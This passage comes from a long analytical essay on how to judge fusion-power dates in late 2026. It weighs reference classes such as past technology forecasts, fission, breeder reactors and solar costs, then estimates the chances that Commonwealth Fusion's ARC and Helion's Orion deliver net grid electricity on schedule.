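| Economy | 17 of 91 | 18% |
| RAND's panel of experts, 1964 | 10 of 61 | 16% |

The energy forecasts are a limited comparison for fusion, partly because there are only 32 of them, from three documents. They also differ in kind, since a forecast of world energy use in 2000 extends an existing trend, while a forecast of the first fusion plant depends on a machine that does not exist. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) may be the closest match because it asked a panel of experts when new things would happen. The panel's forecasts did worst of these groups, partly because their wording was hard to score. For example, the panel expected soldiers to have lightweight rocket weapons by 1984, although the bazooka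 had arrived in 1942.

An uninformed guess would succeed 21 per cent of the time. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 49 per cent of the time, and experts succeeded 17 per cent of the time after the removal of a few outliers. The statistical test showed only that the experts' score was not clearly worse than guessing, so the evidence does not support Mullins's conclusion that every forecasting method, including expert judgement, beat an uninformed guess.

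Mullins also concludes that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early. Of the RAND experts' 58 forecasts, only the 19 whose events have happened count towards their average error. Those events came six years sooner than expected on average, which makes the experts appear too pessimistic. Across the whole study, Mullins could measure the timing of 236 of 423 forecasts. A forecast of something that still doesn't exist has no measured timing error, however late it is, so the measure would leave out every missed date for a fusion plant.

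Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favorable result. They took 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and asked ten senior US Army scientists how far each had come true. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communication scored 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection scored 0.65.

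Part of the difference from Mullins's result comes from the definition of success. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if any country had tested and qualified a complete system, even if no army used it. They also gave partial credit and accepted arrival at any time before 2020. Many of the forecasts described improvements to familiar equipment, such as a guided mortar round, and a working fusion plant would be a much larger step than these.

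The score for direct-fire weapons, 0.50, is relevant because this group included lasers and electromagnetic guns, which, like fusion, had been promised for decades. But the score is less informative than it looks, because the study included two opposite predictions. One forecaster said that aircraft would carry such weapons by 2020 and another said that they would not, so one of the two was bound to be wrong.

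The success rate also depends on which documents the forecasts come from. An earlier study by the firm that Mullins worked for found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded, against 37 per cent in the 2018 study, although both used the 30 per cent rule. Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study, writes in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it was difficult to learn from. Most old forecasts gave no probabilities, many were vague, and he could find no convincing baseline to compare them with. Bold forecasts of new technologies probably succeed less than half the time, but these studies can't narrow the rate much further.

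### Late arrivals and failures

Some technologies arrived after decades of promises. Examples include electric rocket propulsion, once the subject of the same thirty-year joke as fusion, and the detection of gravitational waves. Physicists began looking for these tiny ripples in space in the 1960s, and early claims of detection did not hold up. In 1981 the physicist Kip Thorne bet a colleague that someone would detect them by 2000, and lost. The LIGO observatory detected them in September 2015, after its first set of instruments had found nothing and been replaced.

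LIGO is a good comparison for a scientific milestone such as a Q above 1. Its researchers knew what sensitivity they needed and could work towards it by building larger and quieter instruments, just as NIF's researchers worked towards ignition. LIGO is a poor comparison for a power station, because a detector succeeds once it records a signal and doesn't have to produce anything cheaply.

Turchi compares fusion to early aviation, where hot-air balloons flew first but aeroplanes with heavy piston engines eventually became dominant. The first kind of fusion machine to work may likewise not be the kind people end up using, so a forecast about tokamaks is narrower than a forecast about fusion.

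These cases show that a long run of missed dates can end in success. They can't provide a success rate, because they were listed only for having succeeded. Human hibernation and many forgotten projects belong to the same class of long-expected things.

The fast breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, is a more worrying case. Around 1980 the National Academies' *Controlled Nuclear Fusion* recommended developing fusion far enough to compare it with breeders, solar power and other long-term energy sources. An experimental breeder in Idaho had lit four light bulbs in December 1951. Russia has run breeders on its grid for decades, but no country has built a large commercial fleet, mainly because ordinary reactors were cheaper and uranium never became scarce enough. Fusion could likewise produce net electricity but never be widely built, which is more or less what Lidsky predicted.

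### Nuclear fission

Fission was physicists' first example of how quickly nuclear energy could become electricity. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, and a small Soviet plant at Obninsk began supplying a grid in June 1954, less than twelve years later. About a year after that, in 1955, Bhabha predicted that fusion would take two decades, which was a cautious figure by the standards of the time.

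The comparison failed because fission avoids fusion's main difficulty. A neutron has no electric charge, so it can enter a uranium nucleus without being hot or fast. Once engineers arrange enough uranium correctly, the reaction continues by itself, and water or gas can carry the heat away. Fermi's first reactor worked at room temperature. Governments also paid for much of the development before electricity companies had to, because they wanted reactors for weapons and submarines.

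Fusion has not yet reached the point from which fission took twelve years. Fermi's reactor kept going with almost no outside power, while NIF still draws far more energy than its shots release. Using fission to forecast fusion by counting twelve years from NIF's success in December 2022, which gives December 2034, would therefore start the count too early. Fission is also a single case, and people remember it partly because it was so fast.

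### Fields where forecasters were too slow

Unlike forecasts for fusion and large projects, expert forecasts for solar power have been too pessimistic. Rupert Way and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared 2,905 model projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projected fall averaged 2.6 per cent a year, and no projection reached 6 per cent. The actual fall was about 15 per cent a year. Compounded over ten years, the average projection gives a fall of 23 per cent, while the actual rate gives a fall of about 80 per cent. The International Energy Agency's main scenarios also repeatedly showed yearly installations levelling off, but installations kept growing.

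Those forecasters were wrong about a product that already worked. Factories were making solar panels by the million and could learn from each batch how to make the next one cheaper. Fusion companies don't yet have a product to improve in this way, so solar power's record is no reason to expect a working fusion plant sooner. If a company does build one from small, identical machines, forecasts of how quickly its costs will fall could also be too cautious.

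Recent forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) have also underestimated the speed of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that even AI experts had expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months, a slip ratio between 1 and 3. AI is a poor reference class for fusion because researchers can test a new AI model far sooner than engineers can build a new fusion machine, but the AI forecasts show that a field's insiders can be closer to the truth than its sceptics.

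Older examples of excessive caution are also popular. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. Aird (2020), in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, warns that such stories, which usually concern aircraft and atomic energy, are a biased sample. Sceptical forecasts make better stories when they fail within two years than when they hold for seventy.

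### Weighing the classes

The best comparison depends on what a fusion company has already achieved. Before it has built a machine that shows its design can work, the closest matches are fusion's own history and bold forecasts of other new technologies. Once it starts building a plant based on a working machine, nuclear power stations become a better guide to how late the plant will be. After the plant produces electricity, breeder reactors and solar panels are two very different examples of what can happen next.

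Suppose a company at the earliest stage promises a plant in ten years, and we want to estimate the chance that it will arrive within 13, the latest date Mullins would accept. Counting the years since 1955, with a first-year chance of 1 in 100, gives about a 7 per cent chance of any fusion plant at all. Mullins's rate for technology forecasts is 37 per cent. Weighting the two equally gives 22 per cent. Weighting fusion's own history three to one gives 15 per cent, and nine to one gives 10 per cent. The lower figures seem more reasonable, because many of the forecasts in Mullins's study were about much easier things.

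| Class | Rate or overrun | How well fusion fits |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier dates for fusion plants | None met; counting years gives about 6 to 12% for a plant within ten years | Closest in subject, but all the dates concern one event |
| Fusion experiments | Median slip ratio of 1.65 if current dates hold | Well for delay, though a plant has more new parts |
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations (Albright) | About 45% accurate; under 50% outside computing and communication | Fairly well, since many were bold and untested |
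| Long-range technology forecasts (Mullins) | 37% close to the predicted date | Loosely, since many concerned easier steps |
| RAND's expert panel (Gordon and Helmer) | 16% close to the predicted date | Fairly well, but the wording was often vague |
| Weapons, vehicles and protection (Kott and Perconti) | Average score of 0.65 | Poorly, since many improved on existing equipment |
| Pressurised-water reactors (National Infrastructure Commission) | Median overruns of 47% in cost and 40% in time | Well once a design has worked, poorly before |
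| Solar farms (Inside Climate News) | Average cost overrun of 1% | Poorly, unless a plant consists of many small, proven units |
| First fission plant | Under 12 years from chain reaction to grid | Poorly; one unusually fast case with easier physics |
| Fast breeder reactors | Electricity in 1951, no large commercial fleet since | Well as a warning about cost, but only one case |
| Electric propulsion and gravitational waves | No rate, because both are on the list for having succeeded | Well for scientific milestones, poorly for power plants |
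| Solar costs, 2010 to 2020 | Fell about 15% a year against 2.6% projected | Poorly until a first plant works |
| Recent AI progress (Todd) | Most forecasts too slow; company leaders' slip ratio 1 to 3 | Poorly, because AI developers can test new versions much faster |

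## How should a new fusion date be judged in late 2026?

A base rate is useful only if the past resembles the present, and people who announce new fusion dates often say it no longer does. Bob Mumgaard, the chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, urged a G20 session to "avoid the fallacy that the past is prologue", according to IANS's *Fusion power could reach US grid by 2030s* (2026). He said his company's first commercial plant could put fusion on the grid in the early 2030s.

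### What has changed

Magnets have probably improved the most. The newest ones use a tape that stays superconducting (carries current without resistance) in much stronger magnetic fields than the niobium-tin in ITER's magnets does. If the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure stays the same, fusion power per cubic metre of plasma rises with the fourth power of the field. The field at the centre of the plasma is about 12.2 tesla in SPARC's design and 5.3 in ITER's, so SPARC could get about 28 times as much power from each cubic metre. A machine small enough for one company to build can therefore aim for a gain similar to ITER's.

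NIF's ignition is also new since 2022, though no magnetic machine has matched it.

Mumgaard also credits large-scale computing, artificial intelligence and better materials. Carlos Romero Talamás, who runs the start-up Terra Fusion, told Gizmodo that physics models and measuring instruments have improved enormously. In the same article, however, Arianna Gleason of SLAC said that scientists still need better measurements to check the models against and do not fully understand plasmas that heat themselves. A simulation is most reliable in conditions that experiments have already reached, and SPARC's best plasmas are supposed to go well beyond those.

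Who builds the machines and how they are licensed have also changed. A private company can replace a supplier or drop a design without asking seven governments. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided to license fusion plants under its rules for radioactive materials, which hospitals already follow, rather than its stricter rules for fission reactors. That could remove some of the delay that is usual for nuclear power stations.

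### New reasons and completed steps

Earlier forecasters also had good new reasons for their dates. Richard Post had the tokamak results in 1971, the planners of 1976 had a budget that had nearly tripled in two years, and the MIT group of 2015 already had the new magnets in mind. These advances were real, but more work remained after each one than the forecasters expected.

Completing a step that a power plant requires is better evidence that conditions have changed. In the model with three 20-year steps, completing the second raises the chance of a plant within ten years from 9 to 39 per cent. A new plan for the second step leaves the chance at 9 per cent, or a little higher if the plan is good.

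In June Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, its planned power plant. The papers make it less likely that the design contains a basic mistake, but they are calculations about a machine that has not been built. August (2026) reported the same month, in *Less Than 10 Years?*, that the company had also applied to connect ARC to the grid. In September Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced its largest single order of superconducting tape, from the Japanese manufacturer Fujikura, to speed up ARC's development. An order costs money, so it is better evidence of the company's confidence than an application, though a company can buy tape for a plant that never works.

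The successful magnet tests are different because SPARC and ARC both need working magnets. SPARC would complete a much bigger step if it reached a Q above 1. NIF's ignition completed the equivalent step for laser fusion, but it does little to advance tokamaks.

### What still has to work

A deuterium-tritium plant with 1,000 megawatts of fusion power burns about 56 kilograms of tritium a year. The world's civilian stock is only a few tens of kilograms, and about 5 per cent of it decays every year, so the plant has to make its own tritium from lithium. Each reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron to make another. Some neutrons miss the lithium, so designers add beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when one hits. The plant has to make slightly more tritium than it burns, extract it and return it to the machine. Gleason says nobody has demonstrated this cycle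 at the rate a commercial plant requires. Troy Carter, who directs fusion research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, told Scientific American that companies have yet to address such problems seriously and are leaving them to the national laboratories.

The same neutrons damage the machine by knocking atoms in the metal out of place and creating tiny helium bubbles, which can make the metal swell and turn brittle. No test facility yet produces neutrons of this energy at the intensity of a power plant, so engineers cannot test a wall for its full working life before building a plant. In this year's Fusion Industry Association survey, 57 per cent of companies named neutron-resistant materials as a significant long-term challenge, more than any other issue. Power efficiency and tritium self-sufficiency followed at 52 per cent each, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *Fusion industry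 attracts record annual funding* (2026).

How long a fusion plant can run affects the cost of its electricity. JET's record shots lasted five or six seconds, while a power plant has to run for most of the year. If repairs limit a plant to running 45 per cent of the time instead of 90, the construction cost per unit of electricity doubles. The Straits Times opinion article *Fusion is no longer science fiction, but affordable fusion might be* (2026) argues that investors should treat fusion as "development research, not a 2040 procurement decision".

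Suppliers are another constraint. Companies still worry about getting specialist materials and fuel systems, even though the industry's supply chain spending rose 25 per cent to $538 million in 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion supply chain spend up, but challenges remain* (2026).

Shutaro Takeda told Gizmodo that solving one of these problems "does not automatically solve the others". If four problems each had an 80 per cent chance of a solution within ten years, and the four were independent, the chance of solving all of them would be only 41 per cent. (The 80 per cent is invented.)

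But a first plant could produce net electricity without all four solutions. It could start on tritium bought from fission reactors, replace its inner wall often and sell its electricity at a loss. Tritium, materials and cost are therefore much stronger reasons to doubt a date for a commercial plant than a date for a demonstration plant.

### What people expect now

The Fusion Industry Association has asked companies every year since 2021 when fusion electricity will reach the grid. The figures below come from its 2021 and 2024 slides, and from reports by Nuclear Engineering International for 2022, the American Nuclear Society for 2024 (*FIA publishes snapshot in time fusion industry report*), World Nuclear News for 2025 and the Nuclear Industry Association for 2026.

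| Survey | Expect it by the end of the 2030s | Expect it by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 83% | |
| 2022 | 93% | |
| 2023 | 88% | |
| 2024 | 89% | 70% |
| 2025 | 84% | 53% |
| 2026 | 71% | |

Physics World compared this year's 71 per cent with a 2021 figure of just over two-thirds and concluded that confidence had grown, but the surveys in between suggest a decline. The 2021 figure is also uncertain. The Engineer reported that 71 per cent of companies then thought a 2030s target achievable, which would mean that confidence has not grown in five years.

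The latest drop could be partly due to wording. The Nuclear Industry Association describes this year's question as one about "commercial electricity", while World Nuclear News describes it as one about power to the grid. The drop of 13 percentage points also represents only about seven of the 56 companies. The fall between 2024 and 2025 in the share expecting a plant by 2035 is harder to dismiss. Enlit reported that in 2025, 14 companies gave a later date for the first plant, up from seven the year before.

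In the Fusion Industry Association's *The global fusion industry in 2025* (2025), 31 of 41 companies expected to deliver their own power to the grid by 2035, but only 24 of 45 expected anyone to have done so by then. The association attributes such differences to different companies answering each question, which could just barely explain this one. A simpler explanation is that managers take the inside view of their own project and the outside view of everyone else's.

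Forecasts from outside the survey cover several different events:

| Forecaster | When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Cowley, Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory | September 2026 | Pilot plant with net electricity | By the late 2030s |
| Steven Cowley | September 2026 | Commercial reactor | Around mid-century |
| Alain Bécoulet, ITER | September 2026 | Substantial fusion power from experiments | Within a decade, probably in bursts too short for the grid |
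| Troy Carter, Oak Ridge | June 2026 | Pilot plant | Feasible in the 2030s |
| Carlos Romero Talamás, Terra Fusion | May 2026 | Machine with a gain above 1 after all equipment losses | Likely within ten years |
| Metaculus, 251 forecasters | July 2025 | Plant of 100 megawatts in service | Median November 2041 |

Cowley and Bécoulet, both quoted by TechSpot, disagree less than they seem to. Bécoulet's view implies no useful supply to the grid before about 2036, and Cowley's pilot plant would come shortly after that. Unlike most of the companies in the survey, neither needs a date to raise money from investors. Tammy Ma of Livermore avoided giving a date and told Gizmodo that fusion was worth pursuing "whether it takes us a decade or five".

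### ARC in the early 2030s

Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced in December 2024 that it would build ARC near Richmond, Virginia, and aim for operations in the early 2030s. The design would supply about 400 megawatts after meeting the plant's own needs, according to RT en Español's *Publican el diseño de la primera central de fusión nuclear* (2026). "Operations" is too vague to score, so the test could be whether, by the end of 2036, ARC has sent more electricity to the grid over a full day than the whole plant drew. That deadline is several years later than the company's date and matches a ten-year base rate.

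Counting the years without a plant since 1955 gives a 12 per cent chance of one in the next ten years, which is odds of 0.12 ÷ 0.88, or 0.136. New evidence multiplies these odds by how much likelier it is if the plant is coming:

- Three times likelier: 0.136 × 3 = 0.41, a probability of 29 per cent
- Five times likelier: 0.136 × 5 = 0.68, a probability of 41 per cent

The company's announcement adds very little evidence, but its progress adds more. It has tested its magnets, nearly finished SPARC and raised about $4 billion. If ARC were going to work by 2036, the company would almost certainly have got about this far by now, so we can assume a 90 per cent chance of seeing this progress. The likelihood ratio then depends on how often a developer gets this far when no plant follows within ten years. If the answer is 30 per cent, the ratio is 3, and if it is 18 per cent, the ratio is 5.

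The lower ratio fits the history better. Princeton and Europe finished TFTR and JET, both large and impressive tokamaks, more than forty years ago, and no power plant has followed. The money, the grid application and the tape order should not count as separate multipliers, because they all follow from the same people's belief that the design will work.

The 12 per cent is also the chance that at least one fusion plant is built anywhere within ten years, so the chance for any one project should be lower. If each of the 56 companies in the survey had a 12 per cent chance, we would expect nearly seven of them to have plants by then. ARC is a leading candidate, so it might get two-thirds of the figure, or 8 per cent. Starting from the more cautious 6 per cent for any plant would give ARC 4 per cent.

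| Starting probability | Evidence ignored | Three times likelier | Five times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, all of it for ARC | 12% | 29% | 41% |
| 8%, two-thirds of 12% | 8% | 21% | 30% |
| 6%, all of it for ARC | 6% | 16% | 24% |
| 4%, two-thirds of 6% | 4% | 11% | 17% |

The slip ratio provides a check that does not use the 12 per cent. If "early 2030s" means the middle of 2032, the company promised ARC in seven and a half years. At the median slip ratio for fusion experiments, 1.65, the plant would start in the spring of 2037 and just miss the deadline of the end of 2036. Meeting that deadline requires a ratio of 1.6 or less. Two of the five fusion milestones have ratios that low, TFTR's first plasma and, if its current date holds, SPARC's Q above 1. So even if ARC is certain to work eventually, its chance of working by the deadline is only about 40 per cent.

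That makes the table's 41 per cent too high, since it would be right only if ARC were certain to work. The 29 per cent would require about a 72 per cent chance that ARC eventually works. If SPARC and ARC each have a 70 per cent chance of working as designed, the chance that both do is 49 per cent, and the result is about 20 per cent. This is close to the table's 21 per cent, but five slip ratios are too few for the agreement to mean much.

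The check also depends on which promise we count from. ARC grew out of the compact tokamak that MIT researchers said in 2015 might take "as little as a decade". Multiplying that decade by 1.65 and counting from August 2015 gives early 2032, which matches the company's current date. The promise made in 2024 seems the better starting point, because by then there was a company with a site and tested magnets.

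A reasonable estimate is that ARC has about a 20 per cent chance of running by the end of 2036. The company's own date is less likely to be met. To run by the end of 2033, ARC would need a slip ratio of 1.2 or lower, which none of the five milestones achieved. With no successes in five, Laplace's rule gives a one-in-seven chance. Multiplying that by a 49 per cent chance that the plant works at all gives 7 per cent.

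SPARC could soon change these numbers, and failure would change them more than success. Suppose SPARC has a 70 per cent chance of reaching a Q above 1 by the end of 2028, and that if ARC works by 2036, there is a 95 per cent chance that SPARC met that deadline. Success would then raise ARC's chance of working by 2036 from 20 per cent to 27, while failure would cut it to about 3.

### Orion in 2028

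Helion's Orion has a much nearer date. In February Kirtley told Power Magazine that the company was focused on "getting reliable power onto the grid by 2028". On its website, Helion now promises only "initial operations" in that year. The test for Orion is whether it sends more electricity to the grid than the whole plant draws, again over a full day, by the end of 2028.

The 12 per cent figure covers ten years, so it is too high a starting point for a date two years away. The same formula gives a chance of 2 ÷ (71 + 2 + 1), or 2.7 per cent, for any fusion plant within two years. With the more cautious first-year chance of 1 in 100, it gives 1.2 per cent.

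Helion can point to progress. Walls are going up at the Orion site, and its contract with Microsoft includes financial penalties if Helion does not deliver. In February it announced that Polaris had run on deuterium-tritium fuel and reached 150 million degrees.

The case for Orion depends heavily on how much of each pulse's electricity the machine recovers. For a 50 MJ pulse, fusion has to add 2.5 MJ if the machine recovers 95 per cent, 7.5 MJ at 85 per cent and 15 MJ at 70 per cent. Helion measured 95 per cent recovery on early machines with no plasma in them, according to 1cfe's *Direct Energy Conversion for Fusion*. The paper found no published demonstration of the recovery method on a fusion plasma.

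Neutrons carry away 80 per cent of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion, and they cannot push against a magnetic field. Helion therefore wants Orion to run eventually on deuterium and helium-3, whose main reaction produces only charged particles. That fuel must be heated to about 200 million degrees, and helium-3 is extremely scarce.

Two papers published this year cast doubt on the physics of Helion's design. The French plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas concluded that a reactor like Polaris probably would not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Nicolas told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seem "wrong by orders of magnitude", but admitted to being on the pessimistic side about every company. If Nicolas is right, even 95 per cent energy recovery would not be enough, because fusion could not supply the missing 5 per cent.

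Karl Lackner of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics and colleagues challenged the narrower assumption that the nuclei in Helion's plasma can stay much hotter than the electrons. Only nuclei fuse, but hot electrons also press outwards on the magnetic field. In a plasma with one electron per nucleus, both at the same temperature, the electrons exert half the pressure the field can contain. If the electrons were cold, the field could hold almost twice as many nuclei at the same temperature. Fusion requires two nuclei to meet, so the reaction rate would rise almost fourfold.

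But collisions pass heat from the nuclei to the electrons, and once Lackner's group included this, the requirements became "much more demanding". Helion replies that its pulses end before the nuclei cool. It also argues that its design recovers electricity much more efficiently than older estimates suggest.

A rough calculation shows why they can disagree. *Hybrid simulations of FRC merging and compression* (2025), a study of Helion's type of plasma, gives a peak density of 10²³ particles per cubic metre for a compressed plasma at about 116 million degrees. At that density, a standard formula for deuterium gives about 450 microseconds for the heat to pass to the electrons if they are at 116 million degrees. If they are at 12 million degrees, it takes only about 20 microseconds, because colder electrons take up heat faster. Helion's reaction lasts a fraction of a millisecond, so the answer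 depends on exact timings and temperatures. These are hard for outsiders to check because Helion publishes very little peer-reviewed data on its plasma's performance.

Helion may also have trouble holding the plasma together. The same simulation study describes certain large-scale instabilities as a primary challenge, since they can tilt the ring of plasma or break it up. John Slough, whose research led to Helion and who has since split with the company, expects the violent collisions in Helion's approach to cause a "catastrophic" loss of magnetic field from the plasma. Kirtley, Helion's chief executive, answers that Slough's models are dated and that many instabilities do not have time to grow. In *More on Helion’s pulsed approach to fusion*, he presents short pulses as a way to avoid some of them.

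The papers lower the odds, but by less than their language might suggest. An unusual design attracts critics whether or not it works, and these critics didn't have Helion's data. The change on Helion's website is stronger evidence about 2028, because the company knows its own schedule best and had good reason to keep the earlier promise if it still expected to meet it. The table applies three sets of judgements to the starting odds of 0.028.

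| Reading | Progress so far | The two papers | Helion's new wording | Probability by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | × 5 | × 0.8 | × 0.5 | 5% |
| Middle | × 3 | × 0.5 | × 0.25 | 1% |
| Sceptical | × 2 | × 0.2 | × 0.1 | 0.1% |

The multipliers are guesses, and they overlap if Helion changed its wording because of the problems the critics describe. All three results are still low, mainly because the time is so short. Making the favourable judgements but starting from the ten-year figure of 12 per cent would give 21 per cent instead of 5. On the middle reading, leaving out the two papers would raise the result only from 1 to 2 per cent. The papers matter more over ten years, where progress alone would raise the figure from 12 per cent to 29 and including the papers would lower it to 17. Both results assume that Helion doesn't share the starting figure with any other company.

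The slip ratio gives a similar result. The Microsoft agreement in 2023 allowed about five and a half years, until the end of 2028. Multiplying that period by 1.65 moves the date to the second half of 2032. None of the five fusion milestones was met on time, and Orion would have to meet its date with a design that has not yet shown net electricity in a prototype.

The probability depends more on which event is being forecast than on any of these judgements. Orion could begin operations in 2028, as the Microsoft contract requires, without producing any net electricity. Because construction is already under way, that may well be more likely than not. A headline saying that Orion had started up on time would then be accurate, even though the event given a 1 per cent chance had not happened.

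### How this compares with Metaculus

The Metaculus forecasters put a 25 per cent chance on a 100-megawatt plant by May 2034 and a 50 per cent chance by November 2041. A straight line between those points gives about 33 per cent by the end of 2036. ARC would be large enough to count, but Orion, at 50 megawatts, would be too small.

To get from 12 per cent to the same 33 per cent, a reader would have to treat today's evidence as nearly four times likelier if a plant is coming than if one is not, or about eight times likelier to get there from 6 per cent. The forecasters are therefore fairly optimistic about what has changed, though less so than the companies. If ARC has a 20 per cent chance, the other large plants would need a combined chance of about 16 per cent to bring the total to 33. That seems a little generous because most of their developers have not yet built a machine comparable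 to SPARC, but a Chinese state project could account for some of it.

In the roughly seven months between December 2024 and July 2025, the forecasters' own median date also slipped by 11 months, from December 2040 to November 2041.
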